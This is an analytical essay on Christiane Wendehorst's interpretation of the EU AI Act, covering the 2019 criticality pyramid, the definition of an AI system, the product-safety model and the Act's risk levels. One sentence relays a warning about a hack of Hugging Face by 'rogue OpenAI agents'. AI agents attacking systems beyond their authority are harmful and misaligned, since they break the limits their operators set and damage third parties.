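# Christiane Wendehorst on the EU AI Act's definitions and risk levels

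## Wendehorst's earlier work on grading algorithmic risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It is meant to improve the internal market and promote human-centred, trustworthy AI, with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Parliament and Council took a little over three years to agree on it. The 2024 text scheduled its application in steps, from the bans in February 2025 to the last provisions in August 2027. Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and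 an employer who uses it is a deployer. One body can be both. Wendehorst (2024) points out in *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU* that a public authority may take on a provider's duties if it develops a system itself or substantially changes the system's intended purpose.

Christiane Wendehorst is a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna and Scientific Director of the European Law Institute (ELI), which develops proposals for European legislation. In 2018 and 2019 she was one of two spokespersons of the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the German government. She later edited a German commentary on the AI Act with another member of the commission, Mario Martini of the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. *KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Martini, 2024) explains the Act article by article in 1,178 pages and has several contributors. Wendehorst wrote on the Act's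 purpose in Article 1, the definition of an AI system in Article 3 and the prohibitions in Article 5. Hannah Ruschemeier wrote on the classification of high-risk systems in Articles 6 and 7, so that part of the commentary may not reflect Wendehorst's view.

### The criticality pyramid of 2019

The German government appointed the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) in July 2018 and wanted answers within about a year to its questions about algorithm-based decisions, AI and data. The Commission regarded AI as only one variant of an algorithmic system, raising much the same ethical and legal questions as the others. Its opinion therefore regrouped the government's questions under two headings, one for data and one for algorithmic systems of every kind. The German data protection commissioner (BfDI) dates the opinion to 23 October 2019 in *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019).

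A scheme that grades the risk of all algorithms can do without a definition of AI, because harmless software falls into the lowest risk level. Under the AI Act, the definition comes first, so software that is not an "AI system" is not covered by the rules on AI systems, however much harm it might do.

The commission grades systems by their criticality, meaning their potential for harm, based on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Severity depends on which rights are at stake (such as life and physical integrity, privacy, or protection from discrimination), how badly each person could suffer, and how many people the system affects. The commission includes non-material harm, and it counts harm to society separately because that can exceed the sum of the individual harms.

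Likelihood depends, among other things, on how complex the decision is, whether its effects are reversible and how large a part the algorithm plays in it. The Data Ethics Commission distinguishes three levels of algorithmic involvement, which a loan application can illustrate. If a bank clerk reads a computed score and then decides, the decision is algorithm-based. If the score leaves the clerk little real room to disagree, it is algorithm-driven. If the software refuses the loan and no human decides the individual case, it is algorithm-determined. Both components also depend on whether the State or a private firm runs the system and, in business, on whether the firm has market power. The assessment covers the people involved, the training data and the setting as well as the code, so the same program can be more critical in one setting than in another.

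These factors have no weights, so they provide no way to rank a small loss for millions of people against a grave one for a few. The commission recommended that the legislator develop a uniform, criteria-based assessment scheme, but went no further. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024), a paper on models for classifying AI systems that uses the pyramid as its main example, also acknowledges that determining the potential for harm is not trivial.

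The commission set five levels on this scale, with stricter requirements and deeper intervention as the potential for harm increases. Its summary describes the levels without giving example systems. The examples in the table come from Marit Hansen, a data protection official and member of the commission, who presented its recommendations two years later in *Die KI-Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (Hansen, 2021). She gives separate examples for the lowest and highest levels and a single series for the three between them.

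| Level | Potential for harm | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | No special measures; general product quality rules still apply | Drinks machine |
| 2 | Some | Published risk assessment, labelling, disclosure to supervisors, checks after the event | Dynamic pricing |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use | Personalised pricing |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, a live interface for constant official oversight | Personalised pricing by a firm with market power |
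| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban | Autonomous weapons |

The drinks machine is certainly the commission's own example, because Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained about it in its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020). The paper objects that ascribing a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine does not build trust in digital technology, and it predicts overregulation. The objection is weak for the machine itself, since level 1 brings no special duties. It is stronger against the breadth of the scheme, because if every algorithm is on the scale, every operator has to work out where theirs falls.

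Hansen lists the middle series as dynamic pricing, then personalised pricing, then market power. The table assigns one step to each level, which is an inference from that order but fits the commission's criteria well. The technique hardly changes between steps, but the potential harm grows. A shop that raises its prices for everyone when demand is high does limited harm. Basing the price on who the customer is raises privacy and discrimination concerns, and if the seller also dominates the market, the customer cannot easily go elsewhere.

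Regulation proper begins at level 2, where operators would have to label their systems and publish a risk assessment that also covers risks outside data protection. At level 3, the commission thought licensing "may be justified". At level 4, operators might have to publish the factors behind a calculation, their relative weights, the data used and the decision-making model. Whatever a system's level, its operator would have to label it if people might mistake it for a human in an ethically problematic way.

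A commission produced the pyramid jointly. The Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's *Data Ethics Commission* lists 16 members, with Wendehorst and Christiane Woopen as co-spokespersons. The members included lawyers, computer scientists, philosophers, theologians, and people from industry and consumer protection. They met for at least two days every month, according to FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), and Hansen recounts that they worked on the wording until everyone could accept it, with no dissenting votes. The result is therefore better evidence of what Wendehorst was prepared to sign than of what she would have written alone. In 2024 she still cited the commission's opinion for the term "risk pyramid", while counting six levels in the Act.

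The commission wanted its scheme to become European law through a general EU regulation on algorithmic systems, with more detailed rules for individual sectors. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen*, a paper from Germany's Plattform Lernende Systeme, links that proposal to the concept of criticality. By the time of the proposal, Wendehorst had also made a second, more pointed suggestion about risk.

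### Physical and social risks

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper to consult on policy options for AI. It proposed to confine most new rules to uses of AI that were in a listed sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and whose risk also passed a threshold. Jens-Peter Schneider, Marc Clément, Paul Craig and Wendehorst, legal scholars and practitioners working on ELI projects, replied in June in their own names, not ELI's. Wendehorst concentrated on the private sector, and that part of the reply contains the distinction between two kinds of risk.

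In *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper*, Schneider, Clément and colleagues define "physical" risks as death, personal injury and damage to property caused by unsafe products or activities involving AI. Examples include self-driving cars, drones and care robots. "Social" risks come from bad decisions made with the help of AI, or from improper use of AI. They include discrimination, manipulation, exploitation, total surveillance and, more broadly, people losing control. These risks can arise in hiring, personalised prices, personalised news feeds and predictive policing.

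The argument for separating physical risks from social risks is that AI changes physical risks much less. A fatal traffic accident does the same harm whether the software or the brakes failed, and the law has long dealt with dangerous products. With social risks, people face computing power far beyond their own, and an injustice can go unnoticed in apparently neutral code that others copy and build on. Schneider and colleagues also see an opportunity here, because people can inspect and correct how a machine decides far more thoroughly than how a human does.

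They therefore concluded that the EU should address physical risks by updating its existing law on product safety and liability, and keep them out of the new AI framework. In their view, duties to explain decisions or to use inclusive training data belonged with social risks, and applying them to physical risks too would burden manufacturers for little gain. They wrote that we need makers of autonomous cars to produce cars that "will not kill anybody – full stop".

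The car example also shows that the two dimensions can overlap. A sensor that detects people with dark skin less reliably is both discriminatory and dangerous. The authors would rely on the ordinary safety test before approval to catch this fault. They conceded the overlap, noting that software that supports a doctor's diagnosis can injure a patient and can also change the relationship between patient and doctor. They claimed only that most applications have a clear focus on one dimension.

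For the social side, they proposed general principles for all AI, a blacklist of practices such as manipulation and total surveillance, and a full set of rules, procedures and rights only for defined high-risk applications. They preferred blacklisting where possible because it leaves everything else unrestricted, though they admitted that it is hard to draft a precise ban on a concept as vague as manipulation. They thought high risk should depend on the application and never on the sector, and named recruitment and staff evaluation, the allocation of education places, credit scoring and personal pricing as high-risk applications. They did not consider it decisive whether the law used numbered levels like those of the Data Ethics Commission, as long as the measures were proportionate to the risk.

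In a 2024 footnote, Wendehorst maintains that the 2021 proposal took over the distinction and renamed its two sides "safety risks" and "fundamental rights risks". The documents support this only in part. The proposal did cover both. *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, an assessment by the Freiburg think tank cep, describes the proposal's aim as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. But the European Commission had already put the two side by side in its February 2020 White Paper, to which Wendehorst and the others were replying. cep's summary of that paper, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, lists fundamental rights and safety among the things AI puts at risk, together with the working of liability law. The reply added a definition of each side and a reason for regulating them differently.

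The advice in the reply was to leave physical risks to older law, but the European Commission put safety risks and fundamental rights risks into one law modelled on product safety. The proposal was closer to the reply's other ideas. It combined a list of bans with strict duties for high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses included three of the four examples from 2020 (recruitment, education and credit scoring), but not personal pricing. This resemblance is closer than the one Wendehorst mentions, although it doesn't prove influence either.

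### The consumer study of 2021

In 2021, Wendehorst examined the proposed AI Act for the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection. *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act COM (2021) 206*, whose first part runs to 110 pages, discusses which systems and practices the law should ban or treat as high-risk.

Wendehorst mainly objected that the bans were too narrow. The draft prohibited certain manipulative and exploitative practices only where they caused, or were likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. A system that tricked people out of their savings could fall outside the ban if the harm was only economic. In her slides, *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act from a consumer policy perspective*, Wendehorst recommends covering any significant harm and expanding the list of vulnerabilities that may not be exploited to include individual, social and economic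 ones.

The second complaint in *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act COM (2021) 206* was that the high-risk list included credit scoring but left out the assessment of comparable traits, such as a customer's history of complaints, as well as risk assessment by insurers and personalised pricing in general. For a consumer, these can matter as much as a credit score. The omissions are also hard to reconcile with a scheme that grades systems by their potential for harm, since a list covers only what its drafters thought of or could agree on.

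The Austrian Chamber of Labour sent members of the European Parliament detailed amendments that Wendehorst had drafted for the ministry. The Act as adopted came somewhat closer to her position. Its bans on manipulation and exploitation now refer to "significant harm", without the limit to physical or psychological harm, and protect people in a vulnerable social or economic situation. The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not personalised pricing elsewhere. It is unclear whether her drafts led to these changes, since many others were lobbying on the same articles.

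## What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system with some autonomy that works out from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The seven elements in the table come from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The right-hand column applies them to a program that hardly anyone would call AI, a tax calculator that applies fixed rates to the income a user enters.

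### The seven elements

| Element | Meaning | Tax calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Yes |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Probably |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional | Irrelevant |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that developers encode or that arise from training | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Learns from data, or reasons from encoded knowledge | No |
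| Outputs such as predictions or decisions | Open list of examples | Yes |
| Outputs can influence environments | Potential influence is enough | Yes |

Inference is the only element of the definition that clearly excludes a calculator. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (2026), likewise finds that the other six elements exclude very little. Groß, in *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)* (2025), gives everyday examples of two of these elements. A heating controller that keeps comparing the actual temperature with the target pursues an objective, and a conventionally programmed opponent in a video game influences a virtual environment.

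The autonomy requirement excludes less than it seems to. Groß, a lawyer at the German firm Simpliant, thinks that "varying levels" even allows a level of zero. The Commission requires some independence, but software that takes manual input and produces an output by itself has enough, provided that no human has exactly specified that output. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, point out that this proviso has two readings. If a programmer who writes a tax calculator's formula has thereby specified its output, the calculator lacks autonomy, but only because humans wrote its rules, which is already the test for inference. If not, autonomy means little more than automation, and nearly all software has it.

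Inference must therefore be the main criterion that separates AI systems from other software. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, explains that inference covers both the process of obtaining outputs, which any calculator performs, and the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, mostly during development. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) treats the word "how" as crucial, since an AI system infers how to reach its output. A spam filter trained on labelled emails infers which features suggest spam, whereas a filter that uses a list of forbidden words relies on a programmer to choose them.

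The line between AI systems and other software is hard to draw because recital 12 includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as well as machine learning, but excludes software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Commission counts an early expert system for medical diagnosis as AI, although it works by chaining together rules that doctors supplied. A program for calculating welfare benefits also applies rules that people wrote. The difference must lie in how much the program does when it combines the rules, and the Act provides no measure of that.

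Wendehorst wrote in 2024 that almost everything in the definition is unclear. She doesn't go through the elements there, but refers to her commentary on Article 3 for the reasons. According to the abstract of an article she co-wrote, on the University of Vienna's page *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024), the ambiguities make it almost impossible to distinguish AI systems meaningfully from similar systems. Some elements are clear enough, but they exclude nothing. Wendehorst also thought that part of the scope was predictable, since she expected the Act to cover both machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based systems.

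Part of the trouble is that, as Wendehorst notes, the EU adapted its text to the definition that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, revised in November 2023. The OECD's version, which Groß quotes, mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ from one another. The EU moved both into the list of defining features. That may explain the odd "varying" and "may", which make sense as descriptions of a range but are of little use as conditions. The OECD was also writing a policy recommendation, which carries no fines.

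The European Commission's original 2021 proposal was more concrete and listed in an annex the techniques that counted as AI, including general statistical and optimisation methods. Poretschkin and Naeven recount that critics objected that this would cover too much conventional software. A later draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, replaced the annex with recitals and listed logistic regression, a common statistical method, as machine learning. The final text contains no such list, and logistic regression has been the main disputed case since.

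### The three-factor approach

Wendehorst and Bernhard Nessler, an AI researcher at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria, proposed a three-factor approach to deciding what counts as an AI system. They published it in 2024 in the German IT law journal MMR, with Aufreiter and Aichinger as co-authors. The three factors are how a system came about, what it does in use and what kind of task it has.

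In Wendehorst's summary, the development factor is the role of data or practical experience in building and maintaining the system. The operation factor is how much goal-directed optimisation or search the system carries out in use. A chess program that examines thousands of positions before each move would score high on this factor. The output factor is the system's room for discretion when the task has no formally determined correct answer. Groß illustrates this with a request for a poem about a green frog, which many poems would satisfy.

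The European Law Institute (ELI) then adopted the approach as its position. According to ELI's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024), Wendehorst and Nessler drafted the response, ELI's Council approved it, and ELI submitted it on 11 December 2024. ELI's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) now words the operation factor differently, as "the extent to which know-how is created during operation".

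The two versions can give different results. A spelling checker that remembers a user's corrections gains know-how without searching for anything. A route planner searches for the best path every time, but it is debatable whether a route counts as "know-how". Wendehorst probably didn't mean that a system must keep learning after release, because she observes elsewhere that high-risk systems currently seldom do. Under that test, most of them would score nothing on this factor. It makes more sense to count any solution the system works out during use, which brings the ELI wording close to the original.

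All three factors are matters of degree. Neither Wendehorst's summary nor ELI's account of the webinar gives them weights or sets a threshold. Groß calls the factors fundamentally independent and settles only the easy cases. A system that scores high on all three is an AI system, and one that meets none of them to a relevant extent is not. None of these sources specifies how much of one factor can make up for the lack of another.

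The ratings below are inferences from Wendehorst's wording, and they show where the missing threshold matters.

| System | Development | Operation | Output | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | High | Varies | High | AI system |
| Spelling checker with a fixed word list | Low | Low | Low | Not an AI system |
| Logistic regression for diagnosis | Medium to high | None | Medium | Open |
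| Route planner with a fixed map | Low to medium | High | Low | Open, probably not |
| Tax calculator | Low | None | None | Not an AI system |

Wendehorst names the language model ChatGPT as a generative AI system, and Groß considers its classification as an AI system unproblematic. But Groß's claim that it optimises its behaviour during the conversation is imprecise. A basic language model predicts one piece of text after another without much search, while newer ones often try out and revise several solutions before answering. Both kinds count as AI systems because the other two factors are so strong.

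Wendehorst and Nessler themselves came closest to ruling out a type of software at the February 2025 webinar, where they warned that the Commission's guidelines could misclassify spelling and grammar checkers as AI systems. They can hardly have meant every checker, because Wendehorst's 2024 article lists spell-checking as an exception to the duty to mark AI-generated content, which would be unnecessary if no spelling checker could be an AI system. A checker built on a language model would score like the language model. Groß draws the line elsewhere, between a static list of typos and a checker that adapts to its users.

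Logistic regression is harder. Villalobos-Quesada, who works at Leiden University Medical Centre, examines SPIDeRR, a system that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the questions for their clinical relevance, and training on patient data then gave each answer a weight. In its general form, such a model calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

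where the x values stand for answers about symptoms such as joint pain or morning stiffness, the w values are their weights, and b is a constant. The result p is a probability between 0 and 1. Once training is over, the weights no longer change.

Data and medical expertise both shape SPIDeRR, so it meets the development factor fairly well. It performs no search during use. The output factor depends on whether the output or the task has to be indeterminate. The same answers always produce the same probability, and Groß treats such repeatability as a sign against AI. But Wendehorst's wording refers to the task, and no formal rule determines the right probability of rheumatism for a patient with stiff fingers. Groß's own example of an automated credit rating, which weighs income against payment history, also supports this reading. With one factor absent and two present to some degree, whether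 SPIDeRR counts as an AI system depends on a threshold that Wendehorst's summary doesn't give.

The route planner has the opposite profile. Groß counts a planner with a permanently stored map as a negative example for the operation factor and one that responds to traffic jams as a positive example. This is hard to reconcile with Wendehorst's wording, since finding the shortest path through a road network is a goal-directed search whether or not the map changes. The argument against calling the planner AI concerns its output, since the shortest route on a given map can be found by arithmetic.

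Groß uses the tax calculator as a negative example for the output factor because it leaves no room for interpretation. The only complication is that ELI also counts "domain-specific knowledge" in development, and a large tax program contains plenty of it, though that alone would surely not be enough to make it an AI system.

### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. It calls the capability to infer "a key, indispensable condition" and concentrates on the techniques that developers use to build a system. Language models easily qualify, because they learn from data to predict the next piece of text. The Commission then describes four groups of software that may fall outside the definition even if they infer in a narrow sense:

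- systems that improve or speed up established mathematical methods, such as a learned model that approximates cloud physics for a weather simulation
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or displaying sales figures
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast

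The Commission's reasons for excluding some systems are problematic. It suggests that long-established use may indicate basic data processing, and it excludes some simple machine learning "due to its performance". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticises both grounds in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that the age of a method should be irrelevant, and it finds a contradiction with recital 12. Under that recital, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but the Commission writes that certain models can infer without going beyond it.

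The three-factor approach can offer a better reason for at least one of these exclusions, and that reason doesn't depend on how long engineers have used such methods. A model trained to approximate a physics simulation has a correct answer to match, which is the result of the slower calculation. It therefore scores low on the output factor, even though it learned from large amounts of data.

The guidelines support Wendehorst and Nessler's worry about spelling and grammar checkers. The version the Commission adopted five months after the webinar includes classical language processing based on grammatical knowledge among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches. A grammar checker with handwritten rules fits that description well. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, yet excludes the chess program, which works by searching. This makes it hard to tell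 whether a route planner counts as an AI system.

Misclassifying a spelling checker would rarely matter much, because most AI systems face almost no binding requirements. The definition matters more for software with a serious use. A hospital or bank that relies on logistic regression may have to meet all the high-risk duties or none of them, depending on whether the software counts as AI. Yet the Commission's passage on regression is one of the most obscure in the guidelines. It excludes from the definition systems that "accelerate and approximate traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". Villalobos-Quesada thinks this probably refers to tools that speed up the calculation of regressions, not to regression models themselves. ICCL also concludes that a regression model that helps to decide about people remains within the Act. Poretschkin and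 Naeven think one could argue for either including or excluding regression models.

Before the Commission published its guidelines, Wendehorst wrote that it had the greatest possible freedom in drafting them and that only they would ultimately show which software the Act covers. This overstates the Commission's legal authority. The Commission itself acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could exclude software that the Commission includes, or include software that the Commission excludes, and it may give recital 12 more weight than the Commission did.

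Wendehorst's claim is more convincing as a prediction about practice. Companies and authorities need an answer long before a case reaches the Court, and the definition is vague enough to allow many defensible readings. But the Commission has not used its freedom to settle much. It declines to give exhaustive lists in its guidelines and wants each system assessed individually. Groß concludes that the guidelines add little legal certainty.

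### Rival readings and objections

In a 2026 paper, Poretschkin and Naeven keep inference as the test for an AI system and grade it by how far data shape the way a system turns input into output. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, data only set the numbers in a formula that people have chosen, as in plain logistic regression. At level 2, data also select among options set in advance, such as which variables to use. At level 3, data build the structure itself, such as the branches of a decision tree. At level 4, the system also learns its own way of representing the input, as large language models do.

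They tested this on credit scoring, using a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. They built two scorecards, which give applicants points for things like income and late payments, and both used logistic regression. For the semi-automated scorecard, an algorithm chose the income bands and the variables. For the manual one, the researchers chose them by hand, with the help of statistics from the same data. The semi-automated scorecard reached level 3 and the manual one only level 1, yet they were almost equally good at telling defaulters from other borrowers. They scored 0.852 and 0.850 on a common measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

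If the Commission meant to exclude regression, the Act could cover the first scorecard but not the second, although an applicant would hardly notice the difference. A bank might then avoid the Act by having its staff draw the income bands. The three-factor approach would make this harder because its development factor counts experience as well as data. The analysts' knowledge would count in place of much of what the algorithm had learned, and the two scorecards would get similar ratings on the other factors. The approach would still need a rule for deciding whether those ratings are enough to make a scorecard an AI system.

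Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, are more sceptical of inference as a criterion. They use COMPAS, which assesses the risk that an offender will reoffend, to argue that technically simple software can have high-risk outcomes. Excluding such software invites regulatory arbitrage, especially when a rule-based system contains rules previously derived from statistics or machine learning. They propose "limited controllability" as a better indicator than technical complexity. This is closer to the reason for regulating such software. But it would need a definition of control, because a court clerk may be able to recalculate a score by hand but not to question the weights behind it. It is also further from Article 3(1), which mentions autonomy but not controllability.

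Wendehorst and Nessler's approach also leaves the boundary unclear, because a hospital can't determine whether SPIDeRR is an AI system from three sliding scales without a threshold. In *EU*, the law firm Linklaters partly defends such vagueness by comparing the definition to an elephant, which people recognise more easily than they can define. Courts do work with concepts like this, but the defence is weaker where a wrong guess can lead to a fine, which is Groß's worry about the definition itself. The rival readings have the same problem. Poretschkin and Naeven leave the cut-off between their levels open, and "limited controllability" is also a matter of degree.

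A more serious question is whether the three factors have enough basis in the text. The development factor has a good basis, since recital 12 mentions both learning from data and encoded knowledge. The operation factor fits reasonably well with a system that pursues objectives and infers from its input how to generate an output. The output factor has very little basis. Article 3(1) does not require that a task lack a correct answer, and when a machine learning system reads printed postcodes, there is a correct answer for every envelope. The nearest support is the Commission's remark on autonomy, in non-binding guidelines, that no human should have exactly specified the output.

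One argument for the approach is that recital 12 requires AI systems to be distinguished from simpler traditional software but gives no workable method, so any usable reading has to add something. The Commission added performance and length of use, which have even less support in the text. A court could also adopt the development and operation factors as an interpretation of "infers" and leave out the output factor, but it would then lose the best argument for keeping an ordinary route planner outside the Act.

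## Product safety law, risk levels and high-risk systems

Once software counts as an AI system, how strict the rules are depends on its level of risk. Wendehorst explains this grading by arguing that the AI Act is structured as classic product safety law, which the EU has applied for decades to products such as machines, medical devices and toys.

### The product safety model

Under this model, the law on toys, for example, sets essential requirements, such as that a toy for small children must not have parts they can choke on, and makes the manufacturer responsible for meeting them. Before a toy goes on sale, a conformity assessment must establish that the toy meets them. Depending on the product, the manufacturer does the assessment itself or uses an outside body, usually a "notified body" supervised by a public authority. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product to declare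 that it meets the requirements. Importers and distributors also have duties, and market surveillance authorities oversee the system.

Essential requirements are usually too general to build a product by, so much of the detail comes from harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the law presumes that a high-risk AI system that conforms to the published standards meets the corresponding requirements.

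The AI Act gives the provider the manufacturer's role. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation and instructions, and ensure that the system keeps logs. They must also allow for human oversight and make the system accurate, robust and secure against attack.

Wendehorst traces the Act's best-known feature, its risk-based approach, to product safety law. Machinery law lists high-risk machines, and medical device law sorts all devices into risk classes. Both grade the abstract risk of a type of product, before anyone knows what an individual item will do.

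Wendehorst also names several departures from the model. The Act extends the concept of risk from safety to fundamental rights, and even to dangers to democracy and the rule of law, which she calls unique in product safety law so far. This makes standards much harder to write. Engineers can test how much force a toy withstands, but deciding how large a gap between a hiring tool's rejection rates for men and women is acceptable requires a judgement, and under this model part of that judgement may fall to private standards bodies.

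The Act also places duties on deployers, whereas product safety law had previously treated users only as people to protect. An employer with a high-risk hiring tool must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Wendehorst lists these duties as a separate departure from product safety law, but they partly follow from the Act's wider concept of risk. The harm from a hiring tool, unlike the danger of a faulty brake, depends heavily on whether the employer's staff question its rankings.

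The AI Act's measures to promote innovation have no counterpart in other product safety law either. The main one is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. Companies may also test some high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and extended this testing to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

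The product safety thesis fits high-risk systems best, and the Act has by far the most rules for them. It fits the bans less well because, as Wendehorst concedes, absolute bans have no equivalent in other product safety law. She also thinks that choosing a familiar model helped the negotiators finish before the 2024 European elections. That may explain why they chose it, but it doesn't show that the model suits AI.

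### Six levels of risk

Wendehorst counts six levels in the Act's "risk pyramid". Most accounts, including the European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, count four. Wendehorst's count is higher because it includes general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which developers can build into many systems. The last column of the table gives the nearest level of the 2019 criticality pyramid, inferred from the consequences that each level brings.

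| Wendehorst's six levels | Main consequence | Usual four levels | Nearest level in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Ban | Unacceptable | 5 |
| High-risk systems | Strict requirements, conformity assessment | High | 3 and 4 |
| Systems with transparency duties | Disclosure or marking | Limited | 2 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Additional duties for the model's provider | None | None |
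| Other general-purpose models | Basic duties for the model's provider | None | None |
| All other systems | Almost none | Minimal or none | 1 |

The AI Act matches the 2019 scheme least closely on high-risk systems. It is milder than that scheme, which included official approval and live oversight. Among the uses in Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament and Council. Providers of the other listed systems assess their own.

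Wendehorst stresses that the levels do not exclude one another. Emotion recognition software, for example, can fall under several levels, although a pyramid would give each system only one. A shop that uses AI to read its customers' moods has a high-risk system and must also inform the customers about it. If the shop uses the same software on its employees, it generally breaks the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. And if the software runs on a general-purpose model, the model's provider also has duties at the fourth or fifth level.

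The two levels for models cause a different problem, because a model has no single use by which to grade it. The European Parliament notes that the Act regulates systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the model category inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. That would be right if risk depended only on use, but it also depends on what a model can do. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a warning from the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, that incidents like the hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents are likely to recur. A list of intended uses would hardly have covered such harm.

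Two separate scales would describe the Act better than a pyramid. One would grade uses from unregulated through high-risk to prohibited, with transparency duties added where needed at any permitted level. The other would grade models at two levels. The pyramid still correctly shows that by far the most systems are at the lowest level. One of the few binding rules at that level required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

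Wendehorst thinks live remote biometric identification is wrongly placed at the top of the pyramid. Police might use it to compare the faces of people walking past a camera with a watch list. Article 5 prohibits its use for law enforcement in public places, except for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, averting serious threats such as a terrorist attack, and locating suspects of certain serious offences. The police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

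Wendehorst sees these as conditions for using the technology, and considers it "systemwidrig", contrary to the Act's own system, to put them among the bans. The treatment of recorded footage supports her view. The Act classes searching it for a suspect's face as high-risk, but the police usually also need authorisation for this and must limit the search to what a specific investigation strictly requires.

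The placement does have some effects, though. The AI Act does not itself authorise police to use live identification, so the practice remains prohibited in a member state until national law allows it. The bans have also applied since February 2025, whereas the high-risk rules for recorded footage start only in December 2027.

The 2026 amendments added another ban of this mixed kind. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system has a different purpose but could foreseeably produce such material, its provider can avoid the ban by building in reasonable and adequate safeguards. Product safety law normally imposes such duties on permitted products.

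### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route, in Article 6(1), concerns products that other EU law already regulates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body. Wendehorst gives the example of an AI system that is itself a medical device. The assessor checks whether the device meets the AI Act's requirements as part of the assessment it already needs.

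The second route, in Article 6(2), depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, staff management and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

When the Act was adopted, each area listed one to five specific uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams. The two routes roughly match Wendehorst's earlier distinction between physical and social risks. Annex I mostly concerns safety, while Annex III mostly concerns fundamental rights, with critical infrastructure as the clearest exception.

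Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the system.

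Wendehorst illustrates the exemption with AI for courts. Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. If a judge has to decide whether a landlord may evict a tenant, a tool that reads the file and proposes an answer applies law to facts, so it is high-risk. Annex III also covers a tool for general research in a legal database that only finds earlier judgments on eviction, since this is research into the law. But Wendehorst thinks the exemption could apply to this tool because its task is preparatory and fairly far from the decision.

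Many tools will fall between these two. If a search tool ranks judgments by how well they fit the file and a busy judge reads only the first three, the ranking may well influence the outcome. A court that set up an ordinary language model to propose judgments would be giving a general-purpose model a high-risk purpose, and according to Wendehorst, the court could then have to meet a provider's duties itself.

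### Ebers's objection to fixed categories

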